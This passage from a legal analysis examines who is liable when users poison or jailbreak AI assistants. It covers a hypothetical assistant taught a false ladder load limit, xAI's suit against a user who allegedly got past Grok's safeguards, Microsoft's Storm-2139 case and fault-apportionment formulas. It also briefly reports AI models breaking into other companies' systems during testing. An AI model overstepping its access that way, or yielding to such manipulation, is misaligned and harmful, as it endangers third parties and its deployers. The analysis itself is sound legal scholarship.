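A claimant who gets past Section 230 still has to show that the company did something wrong, and it is difficult to hold a company liable merely for helping its users. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the terrorist group behind the attack, whose members had used the companies' services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding someone's wrong means consciously and culpably taking part in it, whereas these companies had given the group's members the same service as everyone else and then failed to remove them. The companies' recommendation algorithms didn't change the result, because they matched all kinds of content to users in the same way.

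The Court was stricter still in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe, not if it merely knew that they did. A provider has that intent if it encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

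The Court's rule is close to Kutz's view of complicity and far from Lepora and Goodin's, under which a knowing helper is complicit too. It is easier to defend for an internet provider, which can only respond by cutting off a household's access, than for a company that could adjust one feature.

The tool-hire firm would easily escape liability as a helper, since it never wanted anyone to lie about ladders. xAI would probably escape too, unless the plaintiffs could prove that it encouraged these images or built a mode for them. But *Taamneh* interpreted an anti-terrorism statute, though it drew on general principles about aiding wrongdoers, and *Cox* is about copyright. Neither protects a company from a claim that its own product was defective or that it was itself careless. The Grok plaintiffs therefore stress design and missing safeguards, and much depends on whether the court sees xAI as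 having made the images or as having helped other people make them.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has already ruled on whether the user or the company was responsible for a chatbot's output, in a copyright case where Section 230 did not apply. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs when asked. OpenAI argued that the users who typed the prompts were responsible. In November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich held OpenAI responsible. It reasoned that the models had largely determined the output, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and was responsible for their memorising the lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal.

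On this reasoning, xAI would find it hard to blame the users, whose prompts were often just as simple and whose photographs didn't contain the harmful part. The ladder firm would have a stronger defence. It designed the assistant and its rule for memorising claims, but it didn't choose the false figure, which the account holders worked together to put there. The court's emphasis on simple prompts also suggests that a user who dictates the unlawful content, or goes to great lengths to extract it, might bear the responsibility instead.

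## The liability of the manipulating user

The customer who fell off the ladder can sue the 40 account holders as well as the firm. The firm might also sue them, and a prosecutor might charge them. They will defend themselves in much the same way each time, by saying that they only typed something untrue into a chat box the firm provided.

### What the victim can claim

The tort of battery covers many practical jokes that end in injury, as well as punches. The defendant must have meant to cause a harmful contact or known that one was substantially certain to follow. Users who expected nothing worse than a silly answer on a screen don't meet that test. A user who did hope that somebody would fall could not use the chatbot's involvement as a defence, because battery also covers harm caused by indirect means, such as loosening a bolt.

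Misrepresentation fits the facts better. Under the second Restatement of Torts, people who knowingly state a falsehood are liable for physical injury to those who rely on it, if they should have realised that it was likely to lead someone into danger. If they expected someone to pass the lie on, they are ordinarily liable to whoever receives it. The account holders never spoke to the customer, but they told the assistant that the ladder held 200 kg so that it would tell other people.

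Negligence is even easier to prove, because the customer only has to show that a reasonable person would have seen the danger in a false load limit, not that anyone lied on purpose. The account holders can't avoid liability by arguing that the firm failed to catch them, since their plan depended on that failure. Because they agreed on the plan, each is generally liable for what the others did to carry it out, so the customer doesn't have to work out whose chats took the claim past the assistant's threshold.

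False input through the ordinary interface can support all three claims, and the kind of harm matters more than how the input was entered. Negligence law offers little to people who have lost only money, so a shopper whose poisoned assistant recommended a worse product would probably have to prove deceit.

### Breach of the terms

A deployer can sue for breach of contract if the user agreed to its terms and broke them, and the breach caused a loss. Deliberately false input will usually be a breach, because most terms of service forbid misuse in language broad enough to cover it. It is often harder to show that the user agreed to the terms.

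In *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, Goldman explains why a judge ruled in August 2026 that xAI's terms didn't bind the Grok user whose privacy suit stayed in California. The sign-up page mentioned the terms in small grey and white type on black, below a line for people who already had an account. A new user had no reason to read past that line. On the chat page, a large empty space separated the notice from the box where people typed. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) describes a dispute over subscription renewals in which a second judge reached the same conclusion in October about an identical sign-up page.

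Both rulings were about where or how to hear a dispute, but a user who never agreed to the terms also hasn't agreed to their prohibitions or to cover the company's losses. xAI has better evidence of agreement in some cases. According to KQED, xAI told the court in the class action over Grok's images that three plaintiffs had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms, though their lawyers objected that the company had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens.

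Goldman, a law professor, thinks a company could easily fix this by putting the notice above the buttons or requiring a second click. He also describes a case from the same week in which a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause because the company could rewrite it at any time without telling anyone. The tool-hire firm could avoid both problems by having customers sign its terms at the counter.

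### xAI v. Harwood

On 14 July 2026 xAI brought a contract claim against one of its users, Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, calls the case one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user for allegedly generating explicit material.

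According to the complaint, Harwood opened several accounts under false identities, uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children, and used Grok to turn them into sexual images. xAI says Grok refused at first, but he persisted until he got past its safeguards. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that xAI argues the safeguards worked until a determined user defeated them, not that Grok can't produce such material. If that is true, Harwood manipulated the system in the full sense.

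xAI wants a court to declare that Harwood broke its terms, according to Maruf (2026) in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. It also wants unspecified damages and an order permanently barring him from Grok. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) explains that the company wants him to cover its losses if any of his alleged victims sue xAI.

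xAI also says in the complaint that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, although arrests take time and several reports may concern the same person. These figures provide little information about the quality of the reports. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* describes allegations from another lawsuit that one report included only the original photograph, and that xAI didn't respond when police asked for the generated images.

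The figures may also help the people suing xAI. A company that has made tens of thousands of reports can't easily say it didn't expect this kind of abuse. The plaintiffs in the January class action had already alleged that xAI knew of the danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

The harshest criticism comes from a Techdirt writer who has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do. He still thinks it is wrong for xAI to sue one user while its complaint leaves out the company's own part in building and promoting the tool. He recalls that when Grok put Musk in a bikini during the craze for such edits, Musk replied "perfect".

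That joke is weak evidence about images of children, since Musk was laughing at a picture of himself. The broader criticism is fair, but it only affects how much liability xAI can shift onto Harwood. If the allegations are true, nothing xAI did makes him less guilty. No ruling in the case was known as of early December 2026.

### Indemnity for the deployer's own carelessness

xAI's terms include an indemnity, which is a duty to repay someone else's losses. Users must repay any claims and legal costs "arising out of or in any way related to" their use of the service. This wording doesn't depend on fault, so it covers far more than deliberate abuse. If the tool-hire firm copied the clause, the customer's own lawsuit would be a claim related to the customer's use of the assistant. Read literally, the clause would let the firm pay the customer $100,000 and then ask for it back, though a court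 is unlikely to allow that.

Courts are wary of clauses that make one party pay for another's carelessness. The Supreme Court of Texas held in *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction Co.* (1987) that a company can be indemnified for its own negligence only if the contract specifically provides for it. The court later extended the rule to strict liability. The clause quoted in xAI's complaint doesn't mention xAI's own fault, so if Texas law applies, it probably doesn't cover claims that xAI was careless or that Grok was defective. In California, a promise to indemnify someone for a future act is void if that person knows the act is unlawful when doing it. In Britain, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer.

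In July, Techdirt had no sign that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI. If one did and proved that Grok's safeguards were inadequate, xAI would owe damages, but using the clause to recover them would mean asking Harwood to pay for xAI's own fault. If the safeguards were adequate, xAI would probably owe the victim little or nothing. The clause would therefore be most useful for recovering the legal costs of cases that xAI won.

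There is still a good argument for making users repay a careless deployer. The users deliberately deceived the firm and cost it money, so it seems odd for them to reply that it should have caught them. A guard's carelessness in leaving a warehouse gate unlocked doesn't entitle a thief to keep half the goods.

Unlike the thief, the account holders gained nothing that they could give back, so somebody has to bear the loss. The second Restatement would let a company recover in full from someone whose false statement induced it to act, if it was justified in relying on the statement. The tool-hire firm wasn't justified, because it had the correct load limit in its own records. A rival that checked new claims properly and was still fooled would have been.

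How much a deployer can recover from users who deliberately corrupted its system should probably depend on whether the deployer was careful. A careful deployer may still have to pay a victim under strict liability, and it should then be able to recover the full amount from those users. A careless one should recover at most the users' share of the loss. If it could recover everything, it would have less reason to repair an obvious fault that was cheap to fix, at least where the users had enough money to repay it. Neither should recover anything from a user who did nothing wrong, even if its terms of service allow it.

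### Stolen access and false input

Microsoft had much stronger legal grounds than xAI when it sued people for abusing an AI service. In December 2024 it filed a case in Virginia against ten unknown people. In February 2025 it named four members of a network it calls Storm-2139, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says members of the network used customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services could do, and resold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities and other banned content.

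Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) lists claims including computer fraud, racketeering and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's movable property), none of which depends on the user having agreed to any terms. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) even includes three people who don't appear to have made any forbidden content, and whose alleged wrong was complete once they had gained unlawful access.

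Harwood allegedly gave false names, but he used accounts he had opened himself, and Tech Brew notes that there is no evidence he hacked anything. The ladder's account holders also used their own accounts. It is much less certain that people like them break computer-misuse law.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One part of it punishes people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money hadn't gone beyond his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. The account holders were also entitled to use the chat box, so this part of the Act probably doesn't cover them.

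Another part punishes anyone who knowingly sends information or a command to a computer and thereby intentionally causes "damage without authorization". This applies even if the person was authorised to access the computer. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data, which replacing a correct load limit with a false one seems to do. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), which uses Tay as its standard example of poisoning through user feedback, considers such poisoning "very likely" to be damage and therefore a violation on its face. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) had said only that a poisoning attack "could plausibly" violate the Act.

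The weak point is authorisation, because the firm set up its assistant to adopt customers' claims. A defence lawyer will say that the firm therefore authorised the change. The prosecutor will reply that the firm wanted customers to share what they believed, not what they had made up. That is a fair moral point, but applied as criminal law, it could make every fake restaurant review that moves an average rating a federal offence. In *Van Buren*, the Court worried about criminalising a great deal of ordinary computer use, so the more cautious assessment from 2018 seems safer.

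The law on jailbreaks is also unsettled. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that some prompt manipulation may violate federal law. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* examines hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI reads, and finds that on a strict reading of *Van Buren* an attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their access. It contrasts this with typing database commands into a web form, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal because it goes against the form's intended function. By Kerr's reasoning, a jailbreak might be illegal too. His reasoning is harder to apply to the ladder lie, because learning from customers was the assistant's intended function.

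English law is stricter. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts meant to impair the reliability of data. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager who had sent a former employer about five million emails argued that a company with an email address consents to receiving email. The High Court held that this consent didn't cover messages sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a firm that invites customers' claims hasn't consented to lies meant to corrupt its assistant, so the account holders could well be guilty.

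Companies can also sue under the American Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year, but they may be liable under it themselves. After models from two laboratories broke into other companies' systems during testing, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) warned that a company could be liable for recklessness if it deliberately disables an AI's guardrails while leaving it connected to outside networks.

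### Crime through an innocent instrument

Under an old rule of criminal law, people are responsible for crimes they get others to carry out unknowingly. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, saying it was medicine for her baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. English judges upheld the mother's murder conviction even though the poison hadn't reached the baby as she planned. American federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

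A chatbot isn't a person, so courts can treat it as a tool and hardly need this rule. Either way, the prosecutor must prove that the user caused the harm and had the state of mind that the particular crime requires. Typing into the ordinary interface is enough to establish causation, as handing over a bottle was in 1840. The required state of mind is harder to prove. Account holders who expected a laugh didn't intend to wound anyone, but many American states make it a crime to consciously disregard a substantial risk of serious injury, and doubling a ladder's load limit may qualify. If the customer had died, the account holders might have faced manslaughter charges.

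*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* also predicts that prosecutors will bring wire fraud charges over some attacks. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so it doesn't cover the ladder plot, though it might cover a business that planted lies in an assistant's memory to win customers. With sexual images, the crime is usually making, possessing or publishing the image, whatever tool the user chose. Since 2025, US federal law has made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes.

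### Judgments that nobody can collect

The customer might win against every account holder and still receive very little. First, the customer has to find them. Even Microsoft, which has a unit that specialises in digital crime, had to refer to seven defendants by number in its amended complaint. The tool-hire firm's customers may be easier to trace, because people usually show identification or a payment card to hire a ladder, but only the firm has those records. The firm would like somebody else to pay, but it may not want its learning rule examined in court.

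Suing a crowd is also expensive. Divided equally, $100,000 comes to $2,500 for each account holder, less than it would cost to bring most of them to court separately. Many won't have the money, and the law of shared liability determines who bears the unpaid shares. Some may live abroad. An American judgment is of little use against somebody in Iran, and even in a friendly country the customer would need a local lawyer to enforce it.

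American home insurance commonly covers injuries that the policyholder causes by accident, even away from home, but excludes those the policyholder expected or intended. So the more deliberate the user's wrong, the less likely an insurer is to pay for it. The customer's lawyer may do better arguing that the account holders were careless than that they lied.

Debts for "willful and malicious" injury survive bankruptcy, but the Supreme Court held in 1998 that the debtor must have intended the injury. An account holder who was only reckless could therefore have the debt discharged in bankruptcy.

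User liability deters some people and makes clear who did wrong, but it can't be the main source of compensation because the deployer is usually easier to find and better able to pay or insure. Excusing a careless deployer because its users behaved worse will therefore often leave the victim with nothing. A deployer's ability to pay, however, doesn't justify holding it liable for negligence if it was careful.

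### Children and people in crisis

Children can be liable in tort. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a lawn chair as a woman was about to sit on it. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he had committed a battery if he knew she was about to sit there, and he eventually lost. For negligence, courts compare a child with a careful child of the same age and experience, which would excuse many children who taught a chatbot something false for fun. Children can also usually cancel contracts, so a deployer can't rely on its terms or indemnity clause against them. According to Bot Mutiny, a proposed class action filed in October 2026 goes further, alleging that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law.

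American negligence law makes almost no allowance for adults with mental illness, although it would often be wrong to blame them. Someone in crisis who gets around a chatbot's safeguards usually endangers only themselves, as Adam Raine did. Yet an indemnity clause as broad as xAI's could in theory make a dead user's estate pay the company's costs of defending a lawsuit by the user's own family. This is another reason to limit such clauses to deliberate wrongs against other people.

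### Testers

Security testers use some of the same methods as manipulating users. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) observes that researchers probing the limits on a model's output might feed it false information. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, or a state from prosecuting under its own law.

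Good intentions alone don't excuse testers. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux barred the University of Minnesota from contributing after its researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to see whether reviewers would notice. The researchers said they had made sure that none of the code would reach users, but the maintainers hadn't agreed to the experiment.

A tester who wanted to expose the ladder assistant's weakness could teach it about a ladder that the firm doesn't stock, then tell the firm. This would prove the same point as doubling the limit of a real ladder, without putting anyone at risk. Hillel and colleagues took even more care by inventing an animal and training their own models. A tester who takes such precautions has a justification, which means the act wasn't wrong, and the law should protect it more securely than a policy for prosecutors does. A tester who plants a real danger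 in a live system and plans to report it later has no justification and at most a weak excuse.

### Pranksters

Pranksters who didn't foresee an injury can avoid liability for unintended harm only if a reasonable person wouldn't have foreseen it either. Someone who gets a chatbot to swear has a good excuse if a stranger later suffers an unrelated injury. The account holders in the ladder case have a poor excuse, because load limits exist to stop people falling. They are less wicked than people who wanted the customer to fall, but the customer is no better off for that, and each of them could easily have considered the risk before typing the lie.

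### Artists who poison their own work

Some artists corrupt models to protect themselves. In 2023 Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago presented Nightshade, a tool that makes barely noticeable changes to an image to mislead models trained on it. Such a model may draw a cat when asked for a dog. Fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt one widely used image generator's output for a given word. The researchers wanted to make it costly for developers to train on artists' work without permission.

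An artist who uses Nightshade on a picture and posts it on her own website doesn't lie to anyone who looks at it, and she sends nothing to the developer, who comes and copies it. Even if courts decide that such copying is lawful, it is hard to see what duty she owes a stranger to make her picture good training material. Computer-misuse law might conceivably apply, since she intends to impair a model, but she has a much better defence than somebody who submits false input to a system that other people rely on.

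The argument has limits. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages for a trespasser injured by a spring-loaded shotgun that a farmer had set in an empty house. People may protect their property, but not with traps that could maim. Making a model confuse cats and dogs is more like planting a prickly hedge than setting a shotgun, and the developer can avoid the problem by asking permission to use the pictures. Poisoning medical scans would be indefensible, however badly the developer had behaved, because it would injure patients, who had copied nothing. An artist who sold a developer a licence and then delivered poisoned pictures would also have no justification, since the developer would already have her permission.

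## Dividing blame and damages into shares

Suppose a jury finds that the tool-hire firm was careless and that the 40 account holders lied. The customer has a single loss of $100,000, and someone has to decide how much of it each party pays. Computer scientists have devised formulas that seem suited to dividing the loss, but American states use their own rules, which can make the firm pay anything from nothing to $95,000 on the same facts.

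### Degrees of responsibility

The but-for test gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace it with a number. A party's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one supporter could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before one vote could decide anything, so each scores 1/6.

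The tool-hire firm could have prevented the fall by switching off its learning rule, whatever the account holders did, so its k is 0 and it scores 1. The assistant adopts a claim once 20 accounts have repeated it, and 40 accounts repeated this one. Each account holder's chats would have made the difference only if exactly 20 of the other 39 had dropped out, leaving 19. Each holder therefore has a k of 20 and a score of 1/21, or about 0.05. Each member would have scored 1 in a plot of 20 and 1/381 in a plot of 400.

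These scores are not shares, because the firm's 1 and the 1/21 for each of the 40 holders add up to about 2.9. They also don't separate the guilty from the innocent. The customer scores 1 too, because nobody would have fallen if the customer had stayed on the ground. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that such numbers may mean little in themselves but can still rank causes by relevance. Even the ranking is wrong as a guide to guilt here, because it puts the person who got hurt above the people who lied. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for these scores.

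### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed another formula in 1953 for dividing the profits of a joint venture. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use it to divide a group's blame. They imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each correctly expects that at least 10 others will, so his own restraint would achieve nothing and his individual blame is close to zero, though the fishermen as a group are plainly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first measure how much the group could have reduced the chance of harm by coordinating, allow for the burden of doing so, and then divide the result among its members.

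The calculation for the ladder is simple if precautions were free and everyone's behaviour was known. The firm and the 40 holders are imagined joining a group one at a time, in random order. The group can prevent the fall once it contains either the firm or 21 holders, whose silence would leave only 19 accounts repeating the lie. In each ordering, the blame goes to whoever's arrival first makes the group able to prevent the fall. The firm is equally likely to arrive in any of the 41 places. It gets the blame in the first 21, where at most 20 holders have arrived before it, but not in the last 20, where the holders could already have prevented the fall.

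The firm's share is therefore 21/41, about 51 per cent. The holders share the remaining 20/41, which is 1/82 each. If damages followed these shares, the firm would pay about $51,220 and each holder about $1,220.

The general formula for n parties adds up, over every group of size s that includes the party in question,

(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n! × (what the group could prevent − what it could prevent without that party)

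For the firm, the last bracket is 1 if the group includes at most 20 holders and 0 otherwise. For each number of holders, the groups have a combined weight of 1/41. The bracket is 1 for the 21 numbers from 0 to 20, so the total is again 21/41.

The Shapley value is the only division that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total, they must not depend on the parties' names, and if a party contributes more to every group in one situation than in another, its share in the first must be at least as large. The first condition suits damages, which are a fixed sum, but not moral blame, because two assassins can each be fully to blame for one death. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject this condition too. He compared some collective wrongs to a stew, whose flavour nobody can divide among the ingredients.

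The Shapley value doesn't measure culpability any better than the degree of responsibility does. It would give the same shares if the firm had planted the lie on purpose and the 40 holders had repeated it in good faith. The shares also change if one counts the customer, who could have prevented the fall by not climbing. The firm and the customer then get about 38 per cent each, and the 40 holders share about 24 per cent. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) mentions a related complaint, that whoever contributes more to a shared task may get more of the blame when it goes wrong.

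Friedenberg and Halpern do take into account what it would have cost someone to act better. In one of their examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everybody agrees would be good. A member who voted no has a blame score of about 0.07 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units, and 0.12 if it would have cost 500. This adjustment would reduce the blame on a firm whose only possible precaution was ruinously expensive. It makes little difference in the ladder case, because locking the load limits costs little and not lying costs nothing.

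### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party could have expected to bear, averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

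Suppose an account holder thought that each of the other 39 had an even chance of going through with the plan, and that a fall would follow if it worked. Her degree of blame is about 0.28. If she was certain that all of them would join in, it is 1/21, or about 0.05. So this measure also assigns less blame to members of a well-organised plot.

The firm's degree of blame depends even more on whose beliefs one uses. If its managers thought such an attack had a one in 100 chance, the degree of blame is 0.01, and if they never thought of it, the degree is zero. Chockler and Halpern say a court may instead use the beliefs a party should have had. In their example, a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's well-documented side effects is to blame because he ought to have known. This standard is close to the legal idea of negligence, and to what Miller and colleagues demanded of Microsoft after Tay.

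Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and a person's alternatives out of their score, so it still doesn't measure culpability. An account holder who hoped somebody would fall gets the same score as one who thought a fall equally likely and didn't care. None of these measures could replace a jury, but they show that the firm had much more control over the outcome than any one user.

The Shapley value has a more natural legal use in cases where each wrongdoer adds to the damage that earlier ones did. According to Friedenberg and Halpern, the economists Ferey and Dehez (2016) applied it to such cases and got results that matched some existing legal decisions. The ladder case differs because the customer has one injury, which nobody can separate into stages.

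### From fault to dollars

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, without a formula. Suppose it assigns 30 per cent to the firm, 65 per cent to the account holders between them, and 5 per cent to the customer for ignoring a label with the correct limit, and none of the account holders can be traced. The customer's 5 per cent comes off the $100,000, which leaves at most $95,000 to recover. How much of that the firm pays depends on how the law treats the missing holders' share.

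| Rule | Firm pays | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $95,000 | $5,000 |
| Proportional reallocation | about $85,700 | about $14,300 |
| Contributory negligence | nothing | $100,000 |

Several liability means each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the customer loses the holders' $65,000 share. Under joint and several liability, the customer can recover the whole $95,000 from the firm, which may then try to get $65,000 back from the holders.

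Proportional reallocation divides the missing 65 per cent between the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The firm was 30 per cent at fault and the customer 5 per cent, so the firm pays 30/35 of the loss. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, list Connecticut, Illinois and Oregon among the states with such rules. They also cite *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which two solvent defendants were 10 and 40 per cent at fault and a third party couldn't pay. The court rejected an equal split of the shortfall and raised their shares to 20 and 80 per cent.

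Contributory negligence is the old rule that a victim who was at all careless gets no damages. It survives in a few places, including Maryland and Virginia. The rule ordinarily doesn't protect people who cause harm deliberately, but this exception does little to help a customer who can't find them.

Many states compromise by using a threshold. In some, a defendant is jointly and severally liable only if it had at least 51 per cent of the fault. The firm, at 30 per cent, would pay $30,000 there. It would have paid $50,000 if the jury had given it 50 per cent of the fault, but $95,000 at 51 per cent, with the customer still at 5 per cent. Other states bar victims from recovering damages if they were half or more to blame, which wouldn't affect this customer.

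### Failing to guard against a deliberate wrong

Percentages work badly when a defendant's fault was failing to stop someone else's crime. James Santelli was murdered while staying at a motel in Speedway, Indiana, and his estate sued the owner. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices affirm new trial in estate awarded $41,400 in hotel killing*, the jury valued the loss at $2.07 million. The jury assigned 97 per cent of the fault to the murderer, 2 per cent to the owner and 1 per cent to Santelli himself, so the owner owed $41,400.

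A careless party looks almost blameless when compared with someone who meant to do serious harm. If the account holders had hoped to break someone's neck, a jury might assign them 90 per cent of the blame and the tool-hire firm 5 per cent. Under several liability, the firm would then pay $5,000 instead of $30,000 for the same carelessness. By the same reasoning, a guard who left a gate open would pay less the more wicked the intruder turned out to be, which can't be right.

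Section 14 of the American Law Institute's third Restatement volume on apportionment, from 2000, addresses this problem. When someone is liable for failing to protect a victim from a specific risk of deliberate harm, the victim can recover the deliberate wrongdoer's share from that person, in addition to that person's own share. The jury still assigns percentages, but the firm would pay the holders' 65 per cent as well as its own 30, a total of $95,000, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability.

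In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2012), an Indiana appeals court adopted Section 14, reasoning that the motel owner and the murderer hadn't committed separate, independent acts of carelessness, because the owner had failed in a duty to prevent the murderer's act. The state's Supreme Court disagreed the next year (*Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, Indiana Office of Court Services, 2013). It relied mainly on the wording of Indiana's statute, which requires juries to consider intentional wrongs. The court had already read the statute as abolishing joint and several liability, and it regarded that as a fair trade because the same statute had ended the rule that careless victims get nothing. Indiana also doesn't let one wrongdoer recover a contribution from another, so under joint and several liability the owner would have had to pay for the murder with no right to pursue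 the murderer.

The court did uphold the trial judge's order for a new trial on the percentages. It added that a jury may give a careless landowner a larger share than a criminal if the crime could not have happened without the landowner's failure. This softens the result but leaves the jury wide discretion.

Other states avoid the comparison. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have refused to let careless defendants reduce their liability by pointing to deliberate wrongs that they had a duty to prevent or that their carelessness made foreseeable. The more persuasive objection to the comparison is that it doesn't measure how badly the careless defendant did its job. Some critics also say that carelessness and malice are too different to compare, but that seems overstated, since people do judge a drunk driver less wicked than a murderer.

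Section 14 covers only intentional torts, which leaves a gap for corrupted systems. If the account holders expected nothing worse than a silly answer, a court might treat them as merely reckless. In a several-liability state, the firm would then owe $30,000 instead of $95,000, although pranksters are as easy to foresee as people who intend harm. The customer's lawyer also has to choose how to describe the holders. Calling them careless gives their home insurers less reason to refuse payment, but calling them deliberate liars may make the firm pay the full $95,000. Because the holders can't be traced, the lawyer will presumably argue that they lied deliberately.

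Nguyen and colleagues propose a rule that would fill much of this gap. It would make all parties jointly and severally liable when they deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally cause a single, indivisible harm. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability, already make exceptions for spills of hazardous substances. They also base their case partly on an experiment with mock jurors. A state that adopted both this rule and Section 14 would no longer have to decide exactly what the account holders intended before compensating the customer.

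### Who should bear the missing share

The usual argument for several liability is that nobody should pay for more than their own fault. This is a good argument when every wrongdoer is in court and able to pay. Joint and several liability can be very harsh on a minor defendant. In an example that Nguyen and colleagues use, a rich defendant with 1 per cent of the fault has to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because a poor defendant with 98 per cent of the fault can't pay.

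But when the account holders are missing, no rule gives everybody what they deserve. Several liability leaves the customer with $70,000 of the loss for 5 per cent of the fault, which is $65,000 too much. Joint and several liability puts the same extra $65,000 on the firm. The customer glanced past a label, while the firm carelessly allowed strangers to rewrite its safety information, so the customer seems to deserve the extra loss less than the firm does. Reallocation comes closest to what the two remaining parties deserve, because it increases both their burdens by the same proportion, but the customer still pays about $9,300 for the account holders' lies.

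If compensation is the main aim, joint and several liability is clearly best. If the firm traces the holders and recovers their $65,000, it ends up paying $30,000, the same as under several liability. The two rules differ only in who has to look for the holders and who bears the loss if nobody finds them. Looking is easier for the firm than for the customer because the firm has the account records.

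Several liability has another bad effect in states that let juries assign fault to people who aren't in court. The more fault the firm can attribute to anonymous accounts, the less it pays. It therefore benefits from not knowing who its users are, whereas joint and several liability gives it a reason to identify them.

Economists look mainly at incentives. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Taken literally, this would put the cost on the account holders, who only had to refrain from lying, but liability changes people's behaviour only if they expect to pay. Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to avoid it, and the same is true of people whom nobody can trace. Calabresi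 later argued, with Jon Hirschoff, that liability should fall on the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it and to act on that comparison, which in this case is the firm.

The amounts can decide whether a firm fixes its system. Take the earlier estimate that planted load limits create an expected loss of $1,000 a year. A check that costs $500 a year and prevents such falls is plainly worth having. Under several liability, skipping it costs the firm an expected $300 a year in damages, so a firm that thinks only about money will skip it. Under reallocation the figure is about $857, and under joint and several liability it is $950, so either rule makes the check worth buying. Contributory negligence brings it down to nothing whenever the customer has been slightly careless. (Bad publicity and insurance premiums may of course push a real firm to act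 sooner.)

The main objection to making deployers pay all the damages is that it will weaken users' incentive not to corrupt the system. If the deployer always compensates the customer, the users who planted the false information may never be sued. The objection is strongest when those users can be identified and can afford to pay. Microsoft traced attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories to 31 real businesses, and it would be perverse for deployers to pay for what those businesses did.

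Under joint and several liability, the customer can still sue the users, and the deployer can recover the users' share from them if state law provides for it, which Indiana shows is not automatic. None of these rules deters users who can't be found, so making the deployer liable for their share doesn't weaken deterrence. Prosecutors can also charge users who commit crimes, regardless of who compensates the victim. The objection therefore supports preserving claims against users, but it is a weak reason to make the customer bear their share.

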